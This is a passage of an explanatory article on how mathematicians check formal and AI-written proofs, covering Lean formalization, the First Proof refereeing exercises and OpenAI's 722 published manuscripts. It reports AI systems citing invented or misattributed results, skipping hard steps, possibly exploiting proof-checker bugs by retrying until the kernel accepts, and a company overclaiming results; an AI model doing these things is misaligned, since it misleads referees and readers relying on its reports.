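| Liquid tensor theorem | Lecture notes | Minor faults only | Theorem verified |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Later, simplified proof | None | Theorem verified |
| Finite simple groups | Original papers, with one detour | False step in the proof of a major theorem | New theorem fills the gap |
| Stacks Project | Online reference work | No count given | Text formalized |

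Formalizers don't choose proofs at random. Some choose famous theorems. According to Scientific American, for example, an AI system called Gauss has formalized two of Maryna Viazovska's proofs about packing spheres in higher dimensions, one of which won her a Fields Medal. Many experts have already studied such proofs, so we should expect fewer errors in them than in an average paper. Other projects begin because someone has doubts about a proof, as with Scholze's theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and we might expect more errors in those.

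Practical reasons also affect which papers are formalized. Until recently, it was hard to formalize a new paper in a field whose basic theory was missing from the libraries. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics. Any count of errors found by computer would therefore include few from that field, however many its papers contained.

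Uneven publicity makes this selection bias worse. Suppose 100 people each formalize one paper and five of them find a serious error. If all five announce it, but only 15 of the other 95 publish anything, readers will hear of 20 papers, five with serious errors, and the error rate will appear to be 25 per cent instead of 5. We also rarely hear about abandoned projects. Someone who gives up after months on one lemma may have run into a false statement, or may have lacked the time or skill to finish.

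A formal proof may also leave the printed one unchecked. The Fermat project is one example, and a recent dispute over an AI-written proof is a clearer one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. If he is right, the theorem holds, but nobody has checked the paper's argument by computer.

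Small errors exposed by proof assistants are rarely published, because most are easy to fix and some people do not regard them as mistakes. On a mailing list for Isabelle users, Manuel Eberl wrote that it was at most a slight exaggeration to say that formalizing any non-trivial proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. When he wrote to authors about more substantial problems, about half replied. In the same discussion, Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thought that one correction might be the first of its kind to appear in the journal that had printed the original paper. Eberl replied with another, from economics, in which the authors could not easily repair the proof and eventually proved a stronger statement by a much more complicated argument.

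Avigad suggests that mathematicians tolerate small errors well but that these errors are a constant source of confusion and frustration. If Eberl's experience is typical, a formalizer who reports "no error" usually means none worth mentioning. This makes it hard to compare a project that lists every wrong table entry, as Axiom plans to do, with one that reports only false theorems.

A random sample would solve most of these problems. Somebody could draw papers from a list of recent journal articles, formalize each from the printed text, and record every departure from the text, however trivial, as well as any papers they failed to finish. For most of the history of proof assistants, this would have taken too much labour. *EconCSLib* estimates that formalizing one paper now uses about a week's allowance on the most expensive tier of an OpenAI subscription. At that rate, formalizing 84 papers,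 the number Bergman reviewed, would take about five months with four subscriptions. Papers in pure mathematics would often take longer because they rely on more theory that nobody has yet formalized. Experts would also still have to check that each formal statement matched the printed one.

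## Why some mathematicians turned to proof assistants and others did not

Voevodsky, Hales, Scholze and Buzzard did much to draw other mathematicians' attention to proof assistants. All four worried about undetected errors, but each focused on a different weakness in how proofs are usually checked.

### Four mathematicians' reasons

Voevodsky thought the false lemma in his 1993 paper went undetected for so long because readers were too trusting. Around the time he found the error, he was working on 2-theories, a new subject whose formulas were three-dimensional diagrams. Writing it up precisely enough would have taken enormous effort, and few people could have read the result. Voevodsky asked who would catch his mistakes "if even the mistakes in much more simple arguments take years to uncover". He also told Quanta Magazine that he feared mistakes would accumulate as mathematics grew larger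 and more complex.

Voevodsky looked for a practical proof assistant around 2000 and found none. Computer scientists had been developing them since the 1960s, but the subject was almost forbidden among mathematicians. Conversations about it drifted to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The theorem does not affect whether a computer can check an existing proof. Voevodsky blamed the lack of progress on the foundations of mathematics, which he thought were unsuitable for writing out everyday arguments, and he spent years designing new ones. By 2014 he did his own mathematics in a proof assistant and no longer worried all the time about mistakes.

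Twelve referees set out to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and gave up before they could certify it. Hales describes a similar case in his 2013 survey. In 1989, Lam used about 2,000 hours of computer time to show that no arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines has 11 points on every line and exactly one line through any two points. Nobody had independently verified the computation when Hales wrote, and Lam himself would not call it a proof because "it is extremely easy to make programming mistakes".

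Scholze's proof was short enough to read, but he doubted that anyone would read it closely. Study groups around the world were working through his and Clausen's new theory, and as far as he knew they had all stopped before the crucial proof. In *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?*, Buzzard told Strogatz that Scholze had asked him whether his group at Imperial College London had checked the details. The group had spent many hours on the lecture notes, but it had allowed two hours to reach the chapter with the proof and had not checked the details.

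In *Liquid tensor experiment*, the challenge he published in December 2020, Scholze wrote that a mistake in the theorem's proof "could remain uncaught" because other mathematicians were likely to use the theorem without reading its proof. He considered the theorem so important that being 99.9 per cent sure was not enough. He also distrusted his own ability to persuade people. In the selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad, he had twice received full marks for a wrong solution. Later, he convinced some top mathematicians that he had proved the weight-monodromy conjecture, a major problem in arithmetic geometry, before a fatal mistake was found.

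Buzzard's doubts were about the literature in general. In his Xena blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), he dates them to a "mid-life crisis" nine years earlier, when he realised that he "no longer trusted many human mathematicians when it comes to technical details". He first heard of Lean at a talk in Cambridge by Hales, who was proposing a database of precisely stated theorems.

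He is nonetheless 99.9 per cent sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is correct, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, and he says that most number theorists are completely sure. Scholze wanted more certainty than that for his own theorem, which is reasonable because many experts have studied the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while Scholze thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details of his own proof.

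Some of these problems have remedies that don't involve computers. An editor could have asked a sceptical stranger to check Voevodsky's lemma, or a university could have paid someone to spend a month on Scholze's proof. Hales had already had more referees than almost any other author, so his case for a computer check is the hardest to argue against.

### Reasons other than error

People also formalize mathematics because they enjoy it. Buzzard told Strogatz that Lean turns mathematics into a puzzle game, in which stating a theorem creates a level and proving the theorem solves it. He stopped playing other computer games after he took up Lean.

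Proof assistants also make it easier for strangers to work together. Mathematicians who write an ordinary paper together have to trust each other, because a mistake in one person's section can ruin the whole paper. In a formalization project, the kernel checks every proof that a newcomer sends in. Commelin (2023) says that about 15 people helped check Scholze's theorem. Buzzard recalls that a doctoral student from Cambridge, a researcher from Waterloo and a couple of Italian algebraic geometers simply turned up and started work. Formalization can also take people into unfamiliar fields. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn trained as a logician and has since worked on projects in set theory, differential geometry and algebraic topology, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*.

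Proof assistants also appeal to mathematicians because they force authors to be clear about their definitions. For example, "every natural number is a product of primes" is true if the natural numbers start at 1 and we count 1 as a product of no primes, but false if they start at 0. An author can write the sentence without saying which convention applies, and most readers will guess correctly. Lean will not accept it until every term has a fixed meaning. This can be slow. Commelin needed a month to formalize the *statement* of the main technical theorem in Scholze's project, before anyone had begun the proof.

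### Proof as a social process

The best-known objection to formal proof comes from *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), in which the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis criticised plans to prove computer programs correct by formal methods. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as its proof survives being read, explained to colleagues, simplified, generalised and used elsewhere, not merely because a derivation exists. Formal verifications, they argued, could never earn the same trust because they are so long and dull that nobody would do any of this with them.

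Defenders of proof assistants can reply that this social process often does not take place. The study groups that read Scholze's lecture notes stopped before the proof that most needed checking. Roos's theorem was widely used, but mathematicians did not find its error for 41 years. A formal proof also does not need readers in the same way, because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. People have to trust the kernel, but Buzzard says Lean's is small enough that a worried computer scientist could read the code.

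This answers the objection for the steps of a proof but not for its definitions, because the kernel cannot check whether they match what mathematicians mean. We trust the definitions in Mathlib largely because many people have read them, built on them and corrected them, which is the process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. The definitions in a large new file written by an AI system have not been through that process.

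### Understanding as the aim

Other mathematicians accept that formal proofs are reliable but think checking misses the purpose of mathematics. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only part of how they do it. Michael Harris of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that mechanical checking doesn't strongly motivate most mathematicians, who are "looking for something else". In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Collas described what machines produce as the "residue" of mathematical work and not its real product.

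The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports this view. Buzzard praised it as a technical achievement but wrote that it "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". Anyone who wanted to know why the theorem is true would learn more from a good textbook than from the formal proof's 13 million lines of code.

But this is an argument against replacing explanations with formal proofs, which the leading advocates do not propose. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand. Buzzard's grant requires him to produce a document that lets readers explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will produce one. Boldt (2026) argues in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that authors who obtain results with AI should have to supply both a formalization and an explanation written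 by a person. Thurston himself thought formalizing mathematics by computer was worthwhile and would help clarify it.

Scholze is the best example of a mathematician who came to understand his own argument better while others were formalizing it. This happened because people spent a year and a half taking the proof apart and asking questions about it. If an AI system had formalized it in 11 days, Scholze would have had confirmation that the proof was correct, but he would have missed the discussions that helped him understand it.

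### What formalization costs

Most mathematicians probably stayed away from proof assistants mainly because formalizing a proof takes so much work. Expanding (x + y)² takes about 20 lines if you start from the axioms, Buzzard told Strogatz. Lean has commands that do this in one step, but formalization is still slow. Van Doorn estimates that a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks to formalize, even when the library already contains every concept it uses. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit wrote in Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Voevodsky and Proof Assistants* (2016) that mathematicians were "far from sold" on doing such work. Commelin asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of his theorem before starting to formalize it, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

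In 2022, Buzzard thought that formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem would take hundreds of person-years. It became the last theorem to be formalized from a list of 100 that Freek Wiedijk had drawn up about 20 years earlier, according to Xena's *FLT*. The table compares Mathlib with three formalizations by AI systems in the summer of 2026. Its figures come from Anthropic and from Buzzard's blog post, which skybrian quotes at length in a forum thread with the same title.

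| Work | Written by | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Community of volunteers | 2.3 million | Nine years |
| Counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points | OpenAI's Sol, steered by one person | 1.2 million | Three weeks |
| Counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck's | Anthropic's Fable | 1,076 | Four hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic's Claude | 13 million | 11 days |

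Lines of code are a crude measure. Buzzard found some of Sol's code "horrible", and about 7 per cent of the substantive lines in the Fermat proof came from earlier failed attempts. The costs are also uncertain. Buzzard had £1 million for five years, while The Next Web estimates that Claude's output would have cost about $300,000 at list prices, excluding its input and the expense of building the model. Even so, formalizing a proof no longer requires years of someone's career. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, says people no longer need to write Lean themselves because an AI system can generate it.

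Adding to Mathlib, the shared library, still takes a lot of work. Its maintainers want general definitions and short, reusable proofs, and people do almost all the rewriting needed to bring raw AI output to that standard. The library has about 3,000 proposed changes outstanding, more than 600 of them in the active review queue, and does not currently accept reviews by AI. None of the 13 million lines about Fermat's Last Theorem can go in as they stand. Buzzard found that they take nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking whether one theorem is true now takes little effort, but anyone who wants to build on its lemmas may have to wait for a person to tidy them up.

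### A true statement that is not the intended one

Boldt warns that a formalization can contain subtle mistakes in its definitions or theorems, so that it does not match the informal work. We can see how this happens with the twin prime conjecture, on which number theorists have worked for well over a century. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs. In other words, however large a number n we choose, some pair lies beyond it. A correct statement in Lean is

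```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

This says that for every natural number n there is a natural number p such that p is greater than n, *and* p is prime, *and* p + 2 is prime. Now suppose that someone replaces the first "and" with "if … then":

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

The statement is now that for every n there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The change is easy to overlook in English, but it makes the statement trivial. Choosing p = 0 works for every n, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 0 is never greater than n, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The kernel will correctly accept this proof. The author may have named the theorem `twin_prime_conjecture`, but Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

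A reader can catch this kind of mistake by checking what follows from the statement. For n = 100, the correct version guarantees a pair of twin primes above 100, such as 101 and 103, while the faulty version is satisfied by p = 0 and guarantees nothing about primes. A reader who asks for a formal proof of such a consequence will find the fault without studying the original proof. A one-line proof of a famous conjecture is also a warning that the statement may be wrong.

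A formal statement can look right but contain a symbol with an unexpected meaning. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because the natural numbers include no negative ones. Lean will therefore accept a proof that n² − 10n is at least 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic, where n = 5 gives −25. Anyone who uses Lean regularly knows the convention, but an expert in the subject of the theorem may not.

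How much there is to check depends on the theorem. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic reports that people wrote only this line of Lean during the project. The agents wrote and checked all the other statements. A badly stated lemma among the 29,500 cannot make the final theorem false, because the kernel accepts each later step only if it follows from the lemma as stated. But anyone who uses such a lemma outside the project has to read it carefully. For the classification of finite simple groups, even the final theorem takes a lot of reading, because its statement depends on the definitions of all the groups it lists.

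### Faults in the program

A correct statement is of little use if the kernel accepts invalid proofs. In July 2026, a bug caused Lean to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's developers soon fixed the bug (Lean, 2026). Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

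People formalizing a proof they believe in are unlikely to run into such a bug by accident, and if they did, they would probably notice that a hard step had gone through too easily. An AI system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts something is more likely to find one. Buzzard checked for this possibility when he examined Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He compiled the code himself, ran the standard checking tool and asked an AI agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100, which he read and judged harmless. He concluded that cheating was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly develops the mathematics the proof needs.

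Formal proofs are also easier to recheck than proofs checked by a referee. When developers fix a bug in a proof assistant, anyone can run the old proofs through the corrected program, or through a separate checker written by other people. If a referee turns out to have been careless, someone has to reread all the papers that referee reviewed.

### What people still have to check

Checking a formal proof differs greatly from refereeing, as Buzzard's handling of the counterexample to Grothendieck's question shows. A colleague sent him a 12-page argument by an AI system. Buzzard replied that he was not reading informal mathematics written by AI, and asked for a version in Lean. He first looked through the Lean file to make sure it could not damage his computer, since Lean code can run arbitrary commands. He then checked that the theorem used only concepts defined in Mathlib, that it stated that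 a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled. This took him less than five minutes, and he did it without following the argument.

This case was easier than most will be because the objects were already in Mathlib and Buzzard knew the problem well, having once spent a week on it. For a new theory like Scholze's, checking the definitions could take an expert weeks. But the work now grows with the number of definitions in the statement rather than the length of the proof, so a theorem with a short statement and a thousand-page proof may be quicker to check than an ordinary paper.

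Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem takes somewhat different skills from refereeing. Referees look for the hardest step and ask whether the author has overcome it. Here the kernel has already checked the hard steps, and the remaining danger is mistakes in lines that look too simple to be wrong, such as a missing condition or an "if" in place of an "and". The checker needs to know the subject well enough to recognise the intended theorem, and the proof assistant well enough to understand the formal statement. They also need to know which version of the program accepted the proof and whether anyone has since found a fault in that version. If a journal wants to publish a written proof alongside the code, somebody still has to read the written proof.

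## Experts reviewing proofs and reasoning written by AI

When an AI system writes a proof and nobody has formalized it, an expert has to read it to check whether it is right. Mathematicians read many such proofs in 2026, and some kept good records of what they found.

### First Proof

The best records come from First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posed the first batch, ten problems from their own work whose proofs were at most five pages long, and gave everyone a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) specified no formal grading scheme, and mathematicians discussed the answers on a public message board.

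OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on expert feedback, six had "a high chance of being correct", according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. By 20 February OpenAI had lowered the number to five, because the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians had convinced it that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI does not name the experts or say how long they spent on the proof, so we cannot tell whether they checked it and missed the error or only thought it looked right.

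Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, but experts disagreed about one of its proofs, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. *RMA* (2026) describes a later exercise in which mathematicians graded answers to the same problems without knowing which system had written them. An answer counted as correct only if every assigned expert judged it correct, and as inconclusive if they disagreed. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the first answers nearly impossible to vet.

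Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran the second batch of First Proof problems much like a journal (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They gave ten new problems to four AI systems, which had 24 hours and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and combine the output. One answer was missing because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each.

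Thirty expert referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the solutions. They knew the AI systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and two or three referees read each solution. The editors told them to call revisions major if they would need to see the corrected version, and minor if they would trust any competent specialist to fix the fault. A solution could not be graded lower than minor revisions if the mathematics was right and the referees could follow it, however badly it was written.

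| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Of the 39 solutions, the 17 in the first two columns passed. Thirty people worked for two days, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. Referees spend eight to ten hours on an ordinary paper, which is usually longer than 12 pages, so these solutions got unusually close attention.

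The editors' summaries describe two disagreements about a grade. In one, a referee thought a solution was flawless and another wanted minor revisions. In the other, the referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed. But the referees worked in the same place and could ask each other to explain the mathematics, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

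Unlike referees of new research, the reviewers also had known answers to check against. The people who set each problem had already solved it, and another expert had checked their solution. Two of the rejected submissions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and a referee who knows the answer can reject such a proof without finding the faulty step.

### Where the referees found faults

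The referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest steps. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another, for Problem 8, was clear until the crucial step, where it had only a vague paragraph about standard arguments and citations to important works unrelated to the claim.

The referees flagged at least 12 of the 39 solutions for citing something wrong, irrelevant or invented. The most striking case was Problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such theorem. The deduction was trivial, so someone who checked only whether each line followed from the one before would have found nothing wrong.

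ChatGPT made a subtler error in Problem 5, which asks whether a certain random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Its argument required a property to hold from *every* starting state, but the result it cited guarantees the property only from *almost every* starting state. "Almost every" allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. For example, a point chosen at random on a line segment has zero probability of being the midpoint, even though the midpoint exists. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

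In Problem 3, two systems made nearly the same mistake. Suppose several people hold shares of a vote that add up to 1, and each independently votes yes with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which "yes" has at least a probability p of getting at least a share p of the vote, however the shares are divided. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal shares, "yes" needs at least two of the three voters, which happens only 35.2 per cent of the time. The property may well hold for every p up to 1/3, but the mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving the full range might be as hard as a conjecture open for almost 40 years.

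ChatGPT's proof for the whole range up to 1/3 depended on two lemmas, and the UCLA harness relied on a very similar pair. Both systems cited published sources that do not seem to contain the lemmas. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas. They also noted that even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle a version of another open conjecture. Both solutions claimed much more than anyone had been able to prove, so an expert would have had reason to suspect them before finding the false step.

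For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers penalised wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank or openly partial answer. If a right proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, a system can expect to gain from submitting a proof only when it is more likely than not to be right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the test thus takes into account the burden of reading a wrong proof. A journal referee may lose days to a wrong proof, while the authors who submitted it usually lose little except time.

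*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores. ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted solutions to only five problems and got three right. Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, got none right, and *First Proof* (2026) says that all of Humanize's submissions contained major errors.

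Competition problems allow grading on a larger scale. The Open Proof Corpus, by researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and ETH Zurich, contains more than 5,000 AI solutions to problems from 20 competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Аз-буки's *INSAIT и ETH Цюрих представят най-мащабното проучване на математически доказателства* reports that human experts, including Bulgarian olympiad medallists and coaches of national teams, labelled each solution as correct or not. Olympiad problems are hard but have short, known solutions, so this work is closer to marking an exam than to refereeing. The corpus can show which mistakes models make in short proofs, but it does not measure how often specialists miss mistakes in long research papers.

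### A disproof that experts vouched for

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him, but the model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

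According to Boldt, nine people, including Gowers, Daniel Litt and Thomas Bloom, wrote an accompanying article that explained the proof and its significance. A Lean proof of the result followed a month later and supported what they had said.

Bloom's support carries some weight because he had publicly contradicted OpenAI before. In October 2025, one of its executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The model had found existing, valid proofs in papers that Bloom did not know about.

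This is a good result for expert reading, but the conditions were favourable. Nine strong mathematicians concentrated on a single proof, and it probably contradicted what most of them had believed, which gave them a strong reason to look for a mistake. The review of Wiles's manuscript had similar advantages.

Some AI results need less judgement from the reader. In July, according to Boldt, somebody posted a short AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media without any explanation. The conjecture says that a system of polynomial formulas has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant, calculated from the formulas' derivatives, is a non-zero constant. Readers can confirm a counterexample by checking that the determinant is a non-zero constant and finding two different inputs that give the same output. This check doesn't require them to decide whether a gap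 in an argument is acceptable, although understanding why the counterexample works took further effort.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, hypotheses and a citation. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawals.

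Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relies on the website Retraction Watch, says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's November report credits outside experts. The short delay fits either account, and both could be right if people inside and outside the company noticed different faults.

The reported number of results with a Lean proof also varies by source and date. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 of the 372 (34 per cent) in early October. By late November, the repository had Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results, according to Infobae. OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations, which may explain the difference. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New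 Math from OpenAI* (2026).

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total. This figure counts only faults that someone noticed and OpenAI acted on, mostly within a day or so of publication, so it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was most concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof.

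Specialists struggled even to decide what to read. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found seven relevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. In a hostile blog post, *Slopocalypse*, the author complains of scrolling through a long list of papers before realising it was only a fraction of the total.

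### How a referee's habits carry over

Referees check less closely when an author has published sound work in the same area, but an AI system's success on one problem is much weaker evidence that its next solution is correct. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 in the second batch was correct and used an approach that impressed the referees, but its solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" wrongly attributed to the literature. AI systems can also change quickly. ProofCouncil's developers replaced its main base model between June and October, so its earlier results came from a partly different system.

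A model has an advantage here because anyone with access can test it on many problems and measure how often it succeeds. Ten problems are too few for this, because even if they were a random sample, seven right answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The rate may also vary greatly between fields.

Referees who cannot follow a step by an eminent author sometimes assume that the fault is their own. They have less reason to defer to an AI, which may help them catch errors. However, a company's announcement that its model has proved a historic result could also make them deferential.

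Clear writing is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The Problem 8 solution with the missing step was generally lucid, while a correct solution to Problem 7 was so long and badly written that its referees thought it unfit to publish. In the third batch, ProofCouncil had the most correct answers, yet a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition. A human author who explains every small step clearly has probably thought about the large ones too, but a model can produce the small steps without having a proof of the large ones, since textbooks are full of similar passages.

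Many referees go straight to the hardest step. This would have worked for a number of the First Proof solutions, where that step was missing or rested on a false citation, but it is less reliable for catching a sign error like the one in OpenAI's manuscripts. According to Scientific American, models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, or cite published results as if they were stronger than they are. Referees are likely to skim calculations and trust citations, because a specialist would normally have got them right. Abouzaid said that nobody who knew what the words meant would make some of the models' mistakes.

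The principle that authors are responsible for correctness is hard to apply when the author is a program. OpenAI described its manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formalization might contain errors. The warning was honest, but it left the checking to readers. Boldt argues that whoever presents an AI-written proof must take full responsibility for it and so must understand all of it. A person could hardly do this for 722 papers in a day, though it is possible for one.

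Even willing referees would not have enough time. At the First Proof rate of a day and a half per solution, 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days of expert work, or five years for one person. That assumes no manuscript is longer than 12 pages, but many of OpenAI's are over 100. The model needed about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning per result on average, so it can write papers faster than one careful referee can read them. When journals get too many submissions, they first ask for quick opinions on importance. Doing the same here would help, and Buzzard's seven out of 30 suggests that it would remove many papers, but it would not show that the remaining ones are correct.

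Mathematicians also expect later users to catch what referees miss, and this can happen quickly with AI-assisted work. The Komlós conjecture says that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, in any dimension, one can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant in absolute value. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the rapid follow-up work after Guo, Fang and Lu released a technical proof with a constant of about 7.5. Another AI-assisted proof lowered the constant to about 6.9. Bandeira showed that much of the machinery was unnecessary if one did not want the best constant. Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof, and there is now an algorithmic one as well, so the theorem no longer depends on the first argument.

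Most of OpenAI's results are unlikely to attract this much work. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. If nobody was waiting for an answer, few people will build on it or look for another proof.

### What a reader can ask a model to do

A referee who is unsure of a step usually has to send a question through an editor and wait weeks for an answer. A model can expand any step within minutes, as often as the reader likes. In the first batch of First Proof, for example, OpenAI asked its model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them.

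Asking a model to expand a step can help locate an error. If the step is false and the model supports it with five smaller steps, at least one of the five must be false or fail to follow. The reader can ask for more detail on the least convincing one and repeat this until the error is obvious. Katz's questions to Wiles worked this way, and Wiles eventually found that he could not supply what was missing. A model may be less likely to reach that point, and may instead produce a fluent answer to every question or change the argument without mentioning it. The reader should compare each new version with the old one and treat the added text as unchecked.

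Asking an AI for more detail doesn't protect against an invented source. ChatGPT had already given the exact number of the proposition in Guth's paper, and it might have invented more details if asked for a fuller reference, so somebody had to open the paper to check.

The reader can also ask for a formal proof, which few human authors could supply at short notice. Boldt praises OpenAI's July 2026 release of a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known problem about graphs. The release included the full two-page prompt and a Lean formalization of both the new argument and the earlier work it relied on. A reader still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof showed that the reader also has to check that the formal proof follows the same argument as the prose.

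Another option is to give the problem to several systems and compare their answers. In Problem 1 of the second batch, three systems answered yes and one answered no, so at least one had to be wrong. Agreement is less informative, because systems can share a weakness. In Problem 3, two systems relied on similar unsupported lemmas. Both used GPT-5.5 Pro, so they were likely to make the same mistake.

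### Proofs and reasoning traces

A finished proof is a claim that each step follows. A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, including abandoned attempts. OpenAI released a trace alongside the unit distance proof, and Boldt compares that trace to scratch paper.

Suppose a model has to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. In the trace it might first claim divisibility by 12, which holds for n = 3, 4 and 5, then try n = 6, get 210, and drop the claim. It then factors n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers, so one factor is divisible by 3 and at least one is divisible by 2. The claim about 12 is false, but the final proof does not use it. A reader who counted every false statement in the trace as an error would mark down a correct proof, and might also penalise the model for checking its claims.

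A model's reasoning trace might contain a remark that the model cannot prove some estimate and will call it standard, while the finished proof would contain only the word "standard". A referee would very much like to see that remark, and human authors do not normally submit their notes.

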